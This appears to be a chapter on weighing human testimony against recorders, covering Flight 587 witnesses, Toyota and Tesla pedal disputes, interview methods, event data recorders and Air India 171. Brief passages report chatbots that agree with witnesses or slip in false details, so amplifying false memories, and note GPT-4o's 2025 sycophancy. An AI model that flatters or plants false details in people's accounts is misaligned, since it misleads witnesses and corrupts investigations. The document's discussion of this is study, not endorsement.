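American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300, crashed in Queens, New York, on 12 November 2001, killing 265 people. The NTSB's *Witness Group Factual Report* (2002) tallies the accounts of 354 people who saw it in the air. Of these, 56% reported a fire and 22% specifically said there was none. Those who reported fire variously placed it on the fuselage, either wing, either engine or the tail. Only 39 people, or 11%, reported that part of the tail came off.

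The board finally concluded that the vertical stabiliser (the upright tail fin) broke off because the first officer had made excessive rudder pedal inputs. The US aviation regulator reproduces this finding (FAA, 2022). The board thought that the witnesses who reported fire had most likely seen fuel burning as it first escaped, or the effects of engine surges. Most of them had therefore probably seen a real fire, but the break-up had caused it. An investigator who relied on what most witnesses reported would have wrongly concluded that fire caused the crash, a tempting conclusion two months after the attacks of 11 September.

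Some witnesses were much more accurate than others. A man waiting in another aircraft at Kennedy airport, about five and a half miles away, saw no explosion and thought something was "missing or not right" at the tail. A driver less than two miles from the crash site described an explosion that left the rear of the plane "fully enveloped in flames." The first man evidently knew what an airliner's tail should look like. Operators often have the same advantage over bystanders, at least for things they were looking at.

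The tally also shows how errors can enter testimony when other people record it. The NTSB had to work partly from FBI and local police summaries, which sometimes conflicted about what the same witness had said, such as which engine had come off. The board gave priority to what witnesses had written themselves. That was sensible, but it mailed its questionnaires between nine days and eight weeks after the crash, when witnesses had already had time to absorb the news coverage. An early police summary might have been closer to a witness's original memory, even if it was further from the witness's words.

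In a preliminary tally of 349 accounts, the NTSB reported that 18% of witnesses had seen a right turn and 18% a left turn. In the final tally, 8% had seen a turn or bank to the right and 19% to the left. The final tally included only five more witnesses, too few to explain the drop in reported right turns, so the staff must have read or coded some of the accounts differently.

It is better to work out what a truthful person in the witness's position would have seen if each explanation were correct. The NTSB did this after TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island in 1996 and some people suspected a missile. A helicopter pilot had started flying towards the scene about 43 seconds after the plane's centre fuel tank exploded, so the fireball he saw came late in the break-up. In April 2000 the board arranged missile launches in Florida for observers up to 14 miles away, and all of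 them saw a rapidly rising light. A missile attack should therefore have looked like a fast streak, then a second, slower streak from the crippled plane, and then a fireball, but the witnesses had not described that sequence.

### Drivers who were sure they had braked

A driver's account of what his own foot did is often worse evidence than a stranger's account of a distant plane, even though it sounds better.

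In 2010, during a wave of complaints that Toyotas were accelerating by themselves, US regulators inspected 58 crashed cars. NHTSA (2011) published a table comparing what each driver had meant to do with the data from the car's event data recorder. It classed 39 of the crashes as pedal misapplication, meaning the driver had pressed the accelerator by mistake. In 37 of those 39, the agency recorded that the driver had meant to brake, usually because the driver said so. In 29, the recorder showed no braking. Sixteen of the 39 drivers were 75 or older, but eight were under 55.

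NHTSA did not accuse the drivers of lying. Its main report on Toyota referred to the driver's "apparently good faith assertion" of having braked, and the agency used that assertion as evidence. Working brakes can hold a car even at full throttle, so a driver who pressed the brake hard should have slowed down. But someone who sincerely remembers pressing a pedal probably did press one. The account is therefore good evidence that the driver pressed hard and meant to brake, but poor evidence of which pedal the driver pressed.

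Ten years later, NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) reported on similar complaints about Teslas. The agency had data from 118 crashes. In 90% of those it considered relevant, the driver had not braked, and in the other 10% the driver had braked only in the last second. In 97% of the relevant crashes, someone had pushed the accelerator at least 85% of the way down.

In 1989, Richard Schmidt, a psychologist who studied movement, proposed an explanation for how a driver can press the wrong pedal without noticing. A driver can choose the wrong action, or choose the right one and carry it out badly, as when a foot aimed at the brake lands a few inches to the right, on the accelerator. In the second case the driver has no wrong decision to remember. He meant to brake, felt a pedal go down, and then felt the car surge, so he pressed harder on what he thought was the brake.

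*Cars gone wild* (Schmidt and Young, 2010) looked for both kinds of driver in more than a million North Carolina crash reports from 1979 to 1995. A keyword search of the police narratives found 3,740 crashes that the narratives clearly attributed to a pedal error, mostly a foot slipping off the brake, but only 39 in which the car surged as the driver put it into gear and the brakes seemed to fail. None of those 39 drivers blamed human error, and 24 blamed the accelerator or throttle.

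The search can't show that about 99% of drivers who hit the wrong pedal know it. A driver who pressed the accelerator in traffic and sincerely blamed the car would not have appeared in either group, and nobody proved that the 39 had pressed the wrong pedal. A change in the cars provides stronger evidence of pedal error. In the 1980s, manufacturers adopted a lock that keeps the gear lever in Park until the driver presses the brake, and according to Schmidt and Young this cut surges at start-up by about 60%. The lock would not have reduced surges if those drivers had already had a foot on the brake.

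Schmidt and Young went too far in suggesting that essentially all of the 2009–10 complaints might be pedal errors. The paper declares no conflict of interest, but it lists an affiliation with Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Toyota had hired to examine its throttle system. NHTSA's table includes a Lexus whose driver had meant to release the accelerator. The recorder showed continuous pressure on both pedals, and the agency concluded that the accelerator had become trapped. The pedal reading was accurate, but anyone who took it as proof of where the driver's foot was would have misjudged the case.

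Publicity makes the complaints harder to interpret. NHTSA noted that 64 of 75 complaints about fatal crashes arrived after Toyota announced a recall in October 2009, which suggests that news coverage affected what people reported. Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy critical of the agency's findings, replied that owners of Camrys with electronic throttles had complained at higher rates than other Camry owners before any news reports. This could be true even if news coverage influenced the later complaints.

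The argument over Teslas also continues. In March 2026 NHTSA rejected a petition that blamed features such as one-pedal driving, in which lifting off the accelerator slows the car, for making pedal mistakes more likely. It cited very few relevant incidents, according to Claims Journal (2026). A separate petition claims that voltage spikes can create false accelerator readings, and EVXL's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Unintended Acceleration Petition, Finds No Evidence of a Defect* (2026) described it as unresolved. If a voltage spike were shown to have caused a particular crash, the driver who insisted on having braked might have been telling the truth. An investigator should start by assuming that most such drivers are mistaken, but should still check the car for a fault.

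### Lies, mistakes and things nobody noticed

An account that conflicts with the log can be a lie, an honest mistake, or an answer about something the person never perceived. These call for different follow-up questions, and the investigator cannot tell which it is from the conflict alone.

One of the Tesla owners in the 2021 review crashed into the stone front of her house in May 2019. She wrote in her complaint that the car had accelerated suddenly as she turned into the driveway to park. In a longer document, she added that the car had "slowed to a halt" and that she was waiting for the garage door to open fully. But footage from the car's front camera showed that the car never stopped and the garage doors stayed closed.

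She might have invented the halt. But people also fill gaps in memory with what usually happens, and she may have stopped to wait for the door every evening. The log also recorded a press of the brake about 0.4 seconds before impact, which counts in her favour. NHTSA attributed her crash, like the others, to a pedal mistake and did not say that she had lied.

Watching a person's face is not much help in judging whether they are lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined some 200 studies and found that people could tell lies from truth about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It is more useful to ask whether the false detail helps the person and whether it appeared only after they learned what the log contained. In the Key Largo crash, George McGee told the police at once that he had looked down for his phone, which could only hurt him. His claim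 to have braked was probably wrong, but because he had volunteered that damaging fact, he was unlikely to be lying about the braking.

Sometimes a witness has nothing to remember. McGee was looking at the floor, and the Katy driver said that he had passed out. An office worker who has clicked "approve" for an AI agent forty times in a morning may never have read the forty-first request. If an investigator asks whether she authorised the deletion, she may say no, meaning that she doesn't remember one. Her answer is compatible with the approval record, which shows only that she clicked, even though the two seem to conflict. "I don't know" is a useful answer here, and an interviewer who refuses to accept it will probably get a guess, which the person may later remember as a fact.

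### Taking the account

The first interview should happen as soon as the person is medically fit and has had any legal advice the law entitles them to. It should also happen before the people involved have discussed the event with each other, because after that their accounts are no longer independent. In *Memory Conformity*, Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) showed pairs of people an event filmed from two angles, one for each partner, though both believed they had seen the same film. Of those who then discussed it with their partner, 71% reported at least one detail that only the partner could have seen.

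The interviewer should begin with one open request, such as "Tell me everything you remember, starting from when you sat down," and then keep quiet. Follow-up questions should use the person's own words. If he said that the car "went", the interviewer asks what happened when it went, not when it surged. Specific questions come last because each one reveals something to the person. "What was on the screen just before you noticed the problem?" reveals much less than "When did you approve the deletion?", which assumes that there was a deletion and that he approved it.

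The NTSB's questionnaire for Flight 587 followed roughly this order, asking first for a written statement of where the witness was and what they saw or heard, then for particulars such as the plane's direction, falling parts, and smoke or fire. But a witness can read the whole sheet before writing, and so see the suggestion of fire before giving their own account. A spoken interview avoids this.

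Psychologists developed the cognitive interview, in which the interviewer asks the person to picture the scene again, report even trivial details, and sometimes recount events in a different order. Researchers have generally found that it produces many more correct details than a standard interview, but also slightly more errors.

Before finishing, the interviewer should ask how sure the person is about each point likely to be disputed and record the answer word for word, because a summary can turn "I think I hit the brake" into "I hit the brake." An audio recording establishes both what the person said and what the interviewer asked, which matters if someone later claims that a question suggested the answer.

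The investigator should also record everything the person had already seen or heard about the incident, including conversations with colleagues, news reports, camera footage, any statement an employer or lawyer drafted, and any part of the log. The AI agent is a less obvious source. A user whose files have vanished will often ask the agent what happened before telling anyone else, so the agent's explanation may be the first one the user hears. The investigator should save that conversation and ask separately what the user remembers. If the user says that a backup had failed, it matters whether she saw an error message or only read the agent's account of one.

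### Before or after the log

Should the person see the log before giving an account? Police forces have argued about this for years in connection with body-worn cameras.

The Police Executive Research Forum (2014), an association of American police leaders, recommended in *Implementing a Body-Worn Camera Program* that officers be allowed to watch footage of an incident before making a statement. It argued that footage helps officers remember and so makes their reports more accurate. Another argument for this is fairness. An officer who has been through a shooting will get details wrong, and a defence lawyer or prosecutor can present each honest mistake as a lie. A driver or engineer faces the same danger when a company already holds a second-by-second record of what he did.

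*The Illusion of Accuracy* (2017), by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American civil rights groups, and the research organisation Upturn, argues against letting officers watch footage before giving their account. An officer who watches first can fit a false story to the footage, and an honest officer can confuse details he saw in it with ones he remembers. Footage may also differ from what the officer noticed at the time, which matters because American courts judge an officer's use of force partly by what a reasonable officer at the scene would have perceived. Psychologists have also found that rehearsing some details of an event can make related ones harder to recall, so repeated viewing may weaken memories of whatever the camera missed.

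The objection is stronger when the log might be wrong. Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, asked students to type letters that another person read out, and warned them that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter falsely accused them of pressing the key. When the students had been typing fast and the person reading the letters claimed to have seen them press it, all of them signed a confession. In that group, 65% came to believe they had pressed the key, and 35% made up details of how. People will defer to other evidence about a brief, hurried action, and most disputes over pedals and approval buttons are about actions of that kind.

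If an investigator shows an operator a faulty log before taking their account, the operator may come to believe its error. The two sources would then agree, and the investigator would have lost the best chance of discovering that the log was wrong.

The usual compromise is to take two accounts. The person first gives a full account from memory, which the investigator records and locks. Then the person sees the log, preferably the raw entries rather than the manufacturer's interpretation, and gives a second account to explain or correct the first. The investigator keeps both on file and marks anything new in the second as added after the person saw the log.

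Critics call this procedure a trap because it produces contradictions by design. The criticism is fair if the employer or prosecutor treats every contradiction as dishonesty. Interviewers can address this by telling the person beforehand that some differences are normal and that there will be a chance to respond to the log. For incidents involving automation, the two-stage method is clearly better than showing the log first, because an account given after seeing the log is no longer independent of it. The second account is still useful, since an operator may recognise that a timestamp is an hour out or that someone else was using his login.

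### Chatbots as interviewers

A chatbot can take an incident report at once, keep an exact transcript, and ask everyone the same opening question, but it can also give witnesses false memories. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, showed 200 people a video of a robbery and then asked most of them 25 questions, five of them misleading. People questioned by a chatbot built on a language model formed more than three times as many false memories as people who weren't questioned, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same questions in a survey. The false memories were still there a week later.

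The researchers had set up the chatbot to agree with people's answers and reinforce them, so the experiment shows the effect an agreeable AI interviewer can have when it asks a misleading question, not that every AI interviewer has this effect. A model can become too agreeable unintentionally, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in April 2025. In a follow-up, *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn and colleagues had people read an article and then discuss it with a chatbot. When the chatbot slipped false details into the conversation, people formed more false memories and became less sure of what they remembered correctly.

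A chatbot would avoid most of these problems if it read out a fixed set of open questions and neither commented on the answers nor added facts. The agent involved in the incident should never conduct the interview, because its questions could pass on its own mistaken explanation of events.

### Who gets to use the statement

People say less when they expect to be punished for what they say. Schmidt and Young warned that their count of pedal errors was too low, assuming that many drivers are reluctant to admit one. Aviation has dealt with this problem by limiting how others may use a statement.

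Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, maintains, sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. It makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. It also forbids the investigating state to release the statements it takes from people for purposes other than the investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. Because of this exception, an interviewer cannot truthfully promise complete secrecy.

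An English case shows that a court can treat a recording and a statement differently. After a vintage jet crashed onto a road at the Shoreham airshow in 2015, killing 11 men, the police asked for material gathered by the UK's air accident investigators. In 2016 the High Court let the police have cockpit film but refused them the pilot's statements to the investigators, because releasing those would discourage others from speaking candidly. Fear of the consequences may change what a pilot tells investigators, but it doesn't change what a camera records.

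Practice on publishing witness accounts varies. The NTSB included all the witness accounts of Flight 587 in the appendices of its public report, removing only personal details such as addresses and telephone numbers. This probably did little harm with bystanders, who had no reason to fear blame, but publication would be a greater worry for a mechanic or a pilot.

The best-known evidence that protection changes what people say comes from Denmark, which in 2001 gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity from penalties for most errors they reported. Reports to the country's air traffic service rose from about 15 in a year to about 980. Some controllers had evidently not been reporting their errors, although the two counts may not cover quite the same kinds of event, and more reports are not necessarily more truthful ones.

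Most people involved in an AI agent's failure have no comparable protection. An engineer who approved a destructive command usually gives her first account to her employer, who may dismiss her for it, or to the company that built the agent, which would benefit if she took the blame. Where the law allows, an organisation can copy part of the aviation model by having one team take accounts for safety and another handle discipline, with a written rule about what information they may share. Before the first question, it should tell the person which team is interviewing them.

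## What vehicle and aircraft recorders can prove

Once the first account is on tape, the investigator can open the recorder. After a car crash, the disputed entry is often something like "accelerator pedal: 100%", which is a number that one of the car's computers sent to another. No sensor in the pedal measures who or what pushed it down, or what the person meant to do, so the entry doesn't by itself prove that the driver floored it, as most people would assume.

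### From the foot to the report

In most modern cars, the accelerator pedal controls the engine electronically rather than through a cable. Two sensors on the pedal each turn its position into a voltage. A control unit compares the voltages, converts them into a percentage and broadcasts the result on the car's internal data network. The event data recorder, which usually sits inside the airbag control unit, keeps the latest few seconds of data in a temporary buffer. If the car hits something hard enough, the recorder copies the buffer into permanent memory. A technician later uses a download tool to turn the stored values into a table, which an analyst interprets.

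| Link | What can go wrong | How it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foot and pedal | A floor mat or loose object holds the pedal down | Marks on the mat or pedal; readings of accelerator and brake together |
| Pedal sensors | A short circuit or wear changes the voltage | The two sensors disagree, and the control unit stores a fault code |
| Control unit | A software fault leaves an old value in place | The reading stays exactly constant; there may be no fault code |
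| Data network | A message arrives late or not at all | The car slows before the brake reading changes |
| Recorder | The impact is too gentle, the power fails, or an action falls between samples | No stored event, or a file marked incomplete; a missed action leaves no sign |
| Download software | The tool applies the wrong conversion for that model | Impossible values, or a different answer from another version |
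| Analyst | The analyst treats a pedal reading as a decision | The finding describes an intention that no sensor measured |

The second pedal sensor guards against most electrical faults, but not one that shifts both readings together. The unresolved petition about voltage spikes in Teslas alleges this general kind of fault. If the allegation were right, agreement between the two sensors would not be evidence that anyone pressed the pedal.

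Some errors come from misunderstanding what a recorded field measures. US rules let a manufacturer fill the same field with either the position of the accelerator pedal or the opening of the engine throttle. Cruise control can open the throttle when the driver isn't touching the pedal, so the analyst has to find out which of the two the car stored. Recorded speed usually comes from the wheels, so it can be too low when they lock under braking.

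### What the US rules require

The American rules are in Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They don't require carmakers to install a recorder, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) estimates that 99.5% of new light vehicles in the 2021 model year had one that met the rules. Such a recorder must store 15 basic items, including speed, accelerator or throttle position, and whether the brake was on. The manufacturer must also make a tool for downloading the data commercially available.

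The original minimum was five seconds of data before the crash, at two samples a second. A Virginia Tech study for NHTSA found that five seconds missed the start of evasive steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of crashes at junctions and 88% of crashes in which a car left the road. Twenty seconds would cover the driver's actions before the crash in about 90% of the cases studied. In December 2024 NHTSA therefore raised the minimum to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, for cars built from September 2027.

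That date no longer applies. Manufacturers objected that the longer record needed more memory and larger capacitors, which power the recorder if the crash cuts off the battery. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) replaced the deadline with a phase-in. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from 1 September 2028, half from 2029, three-quarters from 2030 and all of them from 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have another year. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay, arguing that the change needed little more than software and a small amount of memory. Because the rule covers only new vehicles, investigators will still be working with five-second records well into the 2030s.

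Even the 2024 rule doesn't require a recorder to store whether driver assistance was on. Several groups asked NHTSA to add this, but the rule changed only the recording length and sampling rate of seven existing data items. In a dispute about automation, the investigator therefore usually depends on the manufacturer's more detailed logs, which raises the access problems seen in Benavides v. Tesla.

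### Between the samples

A recorder that takes two samples a second reads the brake switch every 0.5 seconds, so it can miss a 0.3-second tap on the brake that falls between two readings. If the tap is equally likely to begin at any moment, the chance of missing it is (0.5 − 0.3) ÷ 0.5, or 40%. A recorder that takes ten samples a second would catch the same tap in about three readings.

At 70 mph, a car covers about 15.6 metres between samples at the old rate, and about 3.1 metres at the new one. A single "on" reading for the brake also doesn't show exactly how long the driver pressed it. At the old rate, it could have been a few hundredths of a second or almost a full second.

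The times printed beside the readings are also less precise than they look. Under the rule, a sample labelled one second before the crash may have been taken at any time from 1.1 seconds before impact to the moment of impact. A car at 70 mph travels more than 34 metres in that time. The recorder also doesn't have to read every item at the same instant, so a row that shows both accelerator and brake doesn't prove that the driver pressed them together. The driver may have moved one foot from one pedal to the other between the two readings.

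Recorders sample the brake at intervals, so they can miss a brief tap, but sampling can't explain the absence of three or four seconds of hard braking. When a driver says "I braked," the investigator therefore needs to know how long the braking lasted.

For accuracy, Part 563 requires the recorded speed to be within 1 km/h of the speed the car's own system indicates, and the accelerator or throttle reading to be within five percentage points. Niehoff, Gabler and colleagues compared recorders with laboratory instruments in *Evaluation of Event Data Recorders in Full Systems Crash Tests* (2005). Recorders that captured the whole impact mismeasured the change in speed by just under 6% on average. Many recorders of that generation stopped too early and so understated the change. These crash tests are of limited use in a pedal dispute because laboratories normally tow the test car into the barrier,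 with no driver pressing either pedal.

### Toyota and the limits of not finding a fault

During the 2009–10 complaints about sudden acceleration in Toyotas, NHTSA used recorder data to attribute most of the crashes it examined to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. It also asked NASA whether the electronics could open the throttle by themselves. NASA's engineers studied the 2005 Camry's throttle system, including more than 280,000 lines of software, and reported in early 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that could cause the sudden, wide throttle openings drivers had described.

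NASA did find a defect in one complainant's pedal. A tin whisker, a metal filament finer than a hair, had grown between the two sensor circuits and shorted them. The control unit would normally detect this. NASA worked out that a certain combination of two faults could escape detection and open the throttle, but warranty records didn't show the pattern of fault codes that NASA would have expected if this were happening to many cars.

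NASA wrote that no reasonable amount of testing could prove such a system free of errors, and that the lack of proof against the electronics did not rule them out as a cause. Ray LaHood, the US transport secretary, nevertheless announced that there was no electronic cause.

Two years later, an Oklahoma jury heard different evidence about the same model. In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in her 2005 Camry when, by her account, the throttle stuck and the brakes would not stop the car. She pulled the parking brake, and the rear tyres left long skid marks before the car hit an embankment. She was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota blamed the crash on a pedal error.

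In Bookout v. Toyota, the plaintiffs' main software witness was Michael Barr, an engineer who had spent many months examining Toyota's source code. The throttle computer ran several programs at once. Barr testified that corruption of a single bit of memory could stop one that controlled the throttle and did many other jobs. The throttle could then stay open, and the software meant to detect stopped programs would miss many such failures. When a colleague deliberately stopped the program in a test Camry, the car's backup protection did not always act while a foot remained on the brake. Barr also said that NASA had wrongly believed the Camry's main memory had built-in error correction.

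The failure Barr described might not leave a fault code, so NASA's search of the warranty records doesn't rule it out. But for the same reason, nobody could show from the car that it had happened to Bookout. In October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family. Toyota settled before the jury could set punitive damages.

The skid marks are strong evidence that Bookout was trying to stop, but they don't establish which pedal she was pressing, because a driver who mistook the accelerator for the brake would also pull the parking brake.

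NASA looked for a fault that would explain a wave of complaints and found none, while the jury decided whether a software defect had more likely than not caused one crash. The jury could be right about Bookout even if most of the other drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

According to Barr's evidence, the computer controlling the throttle may also supply the recorder with its pedal reading. If that computer fails, the same failure can make the record of the crash wrong. The investigator should therefore trace how each signal reaches the recorder. A brake reading is an independent check on the throttle computer if it arrives by a separate route, since a reading that passes through the same processor might fail along with it.

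In NHTSA's Toyota study, the recorders gave good evidence of which pedal signal was present, but the agency needed the drivers' statements and inspections of the cars to identify a cause. NHTSA gave the recorders too much credit when it wrote, in a footnote to its 2024 rule, that the study "helped determine the root cause of each crash".

### The Katy crash

The Katy driver's claim that he passed out in Full Self-Driving mode is compatible with the floored accelerator in the recovered data, partly because a driver can floor the accelerator in a Tesla without switching the system off. Pearl (2026) explains in *NTSB Confirms Texas Tesla Had 100% Floored Accelerator Pedal During Fatal Crash* that the car accepts the extra acceleration and stays in self-driving mode, much as cruise control stays on when a driver presses the accelerator.

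He was not necessarily unconscious when the pedal went down. He could have regained consciousness while the car was moving, tried to brake and hit the accelerator by mistake, as many fully awake drivers have done. He might then remember nothing after the highway, which is where his account stops.

The other evidence on his state of mind is mixed. According to Pearl, he said he had not been ill, and medical records showed no drugs or alcohol. The car had been making food deliveries in self-driving mode in the hours and minutes before the crash. His phone held searches such as "FSD is not aggressive enough for city driving". The searches make it more likely that he sometimes pressed the accelerator to hurry the system along, but they are much weaker evidence that he chose to drive at more than 70 mph down a 30 mph street that ended at a house.

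An investigator can check the speed without the pedal sensor. Suppose the car entered the last stretch at 30 mph and accelerated at half the acceleration of gravity, which is hard but realistic for an electric car. It would need about 3.7 seconds and 82 metres to reach 70 mph. A car that gained that much speed on a short residential street must have been using close to full power. Security footage of the car's path therefore supports the power reading, if the investigator can measure the speed from it. But a false pedal signal would also have produced full power, so the footage can't show whether the car accelerated by itself, as the family claims.

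There may be better evidence of whether the driver was conscious. A pedal trace that wavers suggests active control, while a flat line at 100% fits a slumped leg, a panicked stamp or a stuck signal. The forces on the steering wheel might show whether his hands were moving it. The Model 3 also has a camera facing the driver, which the system uses to check that he is watching the road. Its footage, or a log of the attention warnings, would be much more direct evidence than the pedal reading.

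The NTSB has published only a one-page preliminary account of the crash, dated 15 July 2026. According to the board, the street ends at a junction where through traffic has to turn right, and security footage shows the car going straight on. The board has not determined the probable cause and says every aspect of the crash is still under investigation.

Several news reports went further than the NTSB's account, which covers the accelerator and doesn't mention who was steering. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reported that, according to the board, the driver and not the software caused the crash, and that the finding cleared the software. Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, wrote more carefully that the pedal data suggested the software was not to blame, but the headline on his article stated that a human was steering.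 If self-driving stays on when the driver presses the accelerator, the software may still have been turning the wheel.

The sheriff's office arrested the driver on 1 July. Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reported the charge from court papers the next day, and ABC7 Chicago reported that he went before a judge on 2 July and that the court had set a bond. He had entered no plea by mid-July, and no later step in the case is known. The prosecution will probably need more than the pedal reading, because manslaughter in Texas means recklessly causing a death. If the driver passed out without warning, he was not being reckless when he pressed the pedal, though he might have been reckless earlier if he kept driving after feeling himself drift off.

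### Air India 171

Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025. It killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) released its first findings a month later. The AAIB's *Preliminary Report* gives this sequence from the flight recorder and air traffic control:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
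| --- | --- |
| 08:08:39 | Sensors register lift-off |
| about 08:08:42 | Fuel switch for one engine goes from RUN to CUTOFF; the other follows one second later |
| about 08:08:47 | Emergency turbine starts supplying hydraulic power |
| about 08:08:52 | Engine 1 switch returns to RUN |
| 08:08:56 | Engine 2 switch returns to RUN |
| about 08:09:05 | One pilot makes a Mayday call |
| 08:09:11 | Recording ends |

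On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. Both men died, so investigators can't question them. But the denial came seconds after the event, and nobody had shown the speaker any data or suggested an answer, so it is freer of outside influence than most human accounts.

The AAIB paraphrased the exchange and did not say which pilot asked the question. The exact words could matter, because "I didn't do it" and "I didn't touch them" would leave slightly different possibilities open. Fortune (2025) noted that the AAIB drew no conclusions in its report and blamed nobody.

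The engines almost certainly lost fuel. Their speeds fell after the switch signals changed, and both engines relit after the signals returned to RUN, although only one began to recover. The airport's cameras also filmed the emergency turbine, a small propeller that drops into the airstream when the aircraft loses its normal power. It is still uncertain why the signals changed.

The recorder would store RUN and then CUTOFF in several different situations. The second pilot may have moved the switches deliberately and lied about it, or moved them by mistake without realising. He may have told the truth because the first pilot had moved them. Or an electrical fault may have changed the signals without the switches moving.

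The recorded one-second gap, often taken as the time a hand needs to move from one switch to the next, may be imprecise. If the recorder reads each switch once a second, the actual gap could be anything from almost zero to almost two seconds. Nearly simultaneous changes would be harder to attribute to one hand and easier to attribute to a shared fault, so the investigators need to establish the sampling rate before they rely on the gap.

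The switches have a lock, so a pilot must lift each one before moving it. In 2018 the US aviation regulator warned that some Boeing 737s had switches installed with the lock disengaged. The 787's switches have a similar design. Because the warning was advisory, Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections. Its maintenance records for the aircraft showed no reported defect in the switches since 2023. A failed lock would make an accidental movement easier, but something would still have had to move both switches about a second apart.

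The Federation of Indian Pilots, which has an obvious interest in defending its profession, ran its own simulator tests. Chitra, in *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash*, reports that the federation believes the switches stayed in RUN during the first seconds of the flight, and that engineers suspect a systems or electrical failure. The AAIB's timeline also has the switches in RUN for about three seconds after lift-off. If the aircraft lost power before the switch signals changed, the switches can't have caused that loss. A simulator can show how long the emergency turbine should take to appear after a power failure, but not when power failed on this aircraft. To find that out, investigators have to match the airport camera's clock to the recorder's, to within a second or so.

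The final report on Air India flight 171 does not appear to have been published. Ryan (2026), in *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed*, attributed the delay to unfinished work on the engines, which investigators had tested in April. Gokulan, in *One year after India's deadliest air disaster*, reported that the AAIB gave no date for the report on the first anniversary. Later that month, Free Press Journal's *Jet Engine Manufacturer GE Aerospace Submits AI-171 Engines' Analysis To AAIB* said the report would probably appear within two months. On 3 August, the German aviation site aero.de wrote in *Indien* (2026) that there was still no full report. The evidence so far does not establish that a pilot cut off the fuel, or that the electronics did.

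### Checking a recorder against something else

A recorder deserves more trust when evidence that did not pass through its wiring agrees with it. Marks at the scene are often the simplest such evidence. Suppose a recorder shows no braking, but 30 metres of fresh skid marks lead to where the car stopped. On dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car that skids to a halt in 30 metres started at √(2 × 0.7 × 9.81 × 30), or about 20 metres a second (45 mph), and skidded for about three seconds. Even a slow recorder should have recorded the braking in five or six samples, so either the brake reading is wrong or another vehicle left the marks. A lack of marks is weaker evidence that the car did not brake, because antilock brakes may leave only faint ones.

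A hard impact can also leave marks on people and parts, such as the pattern of a pedal pressed into the sole of a shoe. Like other physical evidence, these marks need careful interpretation. The AAIB found both of Flight 171's thrust levers near idle, but the recorder showed them at take-off thrust until impact, so the crash may well have moved them. The fuel switches, which the AAIB found in RUN, did match their last recorded position.

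An investigator can calculate a car's speed from video without relying on the car's sensors. The investigator measures the distance between two fixed objects, such as gateposts, and counts the frames the car takes to pass between them. If the posts are 20 metres apart and the camera records 30 frames a second, a car that takes 19 frames is doing about 71 mph, and one that takes 20 is doing about 67 mph. Miscounting by one frame therefore changes the result by three or four mph. Home cameras don't always keep a steady frame rate, so the investigator should test the camera first.

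Another control unit can help check a record if it has its own sensors. In a two-car collision, the other car's recorder is ideal because the cars' changes in speed must be inversely proportional to their weights. If a 1,500-kilogram car changed speed by 20 mph along the line of impact, the 2,000-kilogram car it hit should have changed speed by about 15 mph. A large mismatch means that at least one record is wrong or incomplete.

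Two copies of the same message are much less useful. If the recorder and the manufacturer's server both stored the pedal value that one control unit broadcast, their records will match even when the value is false. Flight 171 carried two flight recorders, which stored the same combined stream of data. The rear one was too badly damaged to read by normal means. Its data would have been a poor check on the fuel-switch signals, but might have helped establish the order of events. The rear recorder ran on the aircraft's main electrical supply, while the front one had its own backup, so the time the rear one stopped might have shown when the main power failed.

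The AAIB used an indirect but sound method to read the front recorder's data. It removed the memory unit, which was in good condition, and mounted it on an identical, undamaged recorder. The download covered about 49 hours and six flights. Data from the earlier flights are useful for checking a sensor, because a fuel-switch signal that had flickered on a previous trip would make an electrical fault more likely.

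Investigators can also run an exemplar test, in which they try to reproduce the event with an identical part or vehicle. Such a test can show that an explanation is physically possible, but it is weaker evidence that the event happened that way. In Bookout, the test Camry showed that a dead task could hold a throttle open, but it didn't show that a task had died in Bookout's car. Likewise, finding no defect in another vehicle's part doesn't show that the part in the crash had none.

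Press coverage of the fuel switches overlooked this. In February 2026 the crew of a different Air India 787, on Flight 132 from London to Bengaluru, reported a problem with a fuel switch. According to IANS's *Air India plane's fuel control switches found to be okay*, inspectors compared the force needed to unlock that switch with the force needed for others and found all within limits. The ministry added that a video circulating on social media showed an incorrect way of operating the switch. India's regulator then ordered further tests by the manufacturer in Seattle. According to The New Indian Express's *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026), a minister told parliament in July that the examination had found no abnormality, though inspection of the complete module was still under way.

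Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026) attributed this result to the aircraft that had crashed, but The New Indian Express and News Arena India traced the tests to the report from the London flight. The result is mildly reassuring about the design and about the one switch a pilot had complained about. It is not evidence that the switches on Flight 171 were sound, because the Seattle tests did not include them.

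## What an AI agent's log shows and what it leaves out

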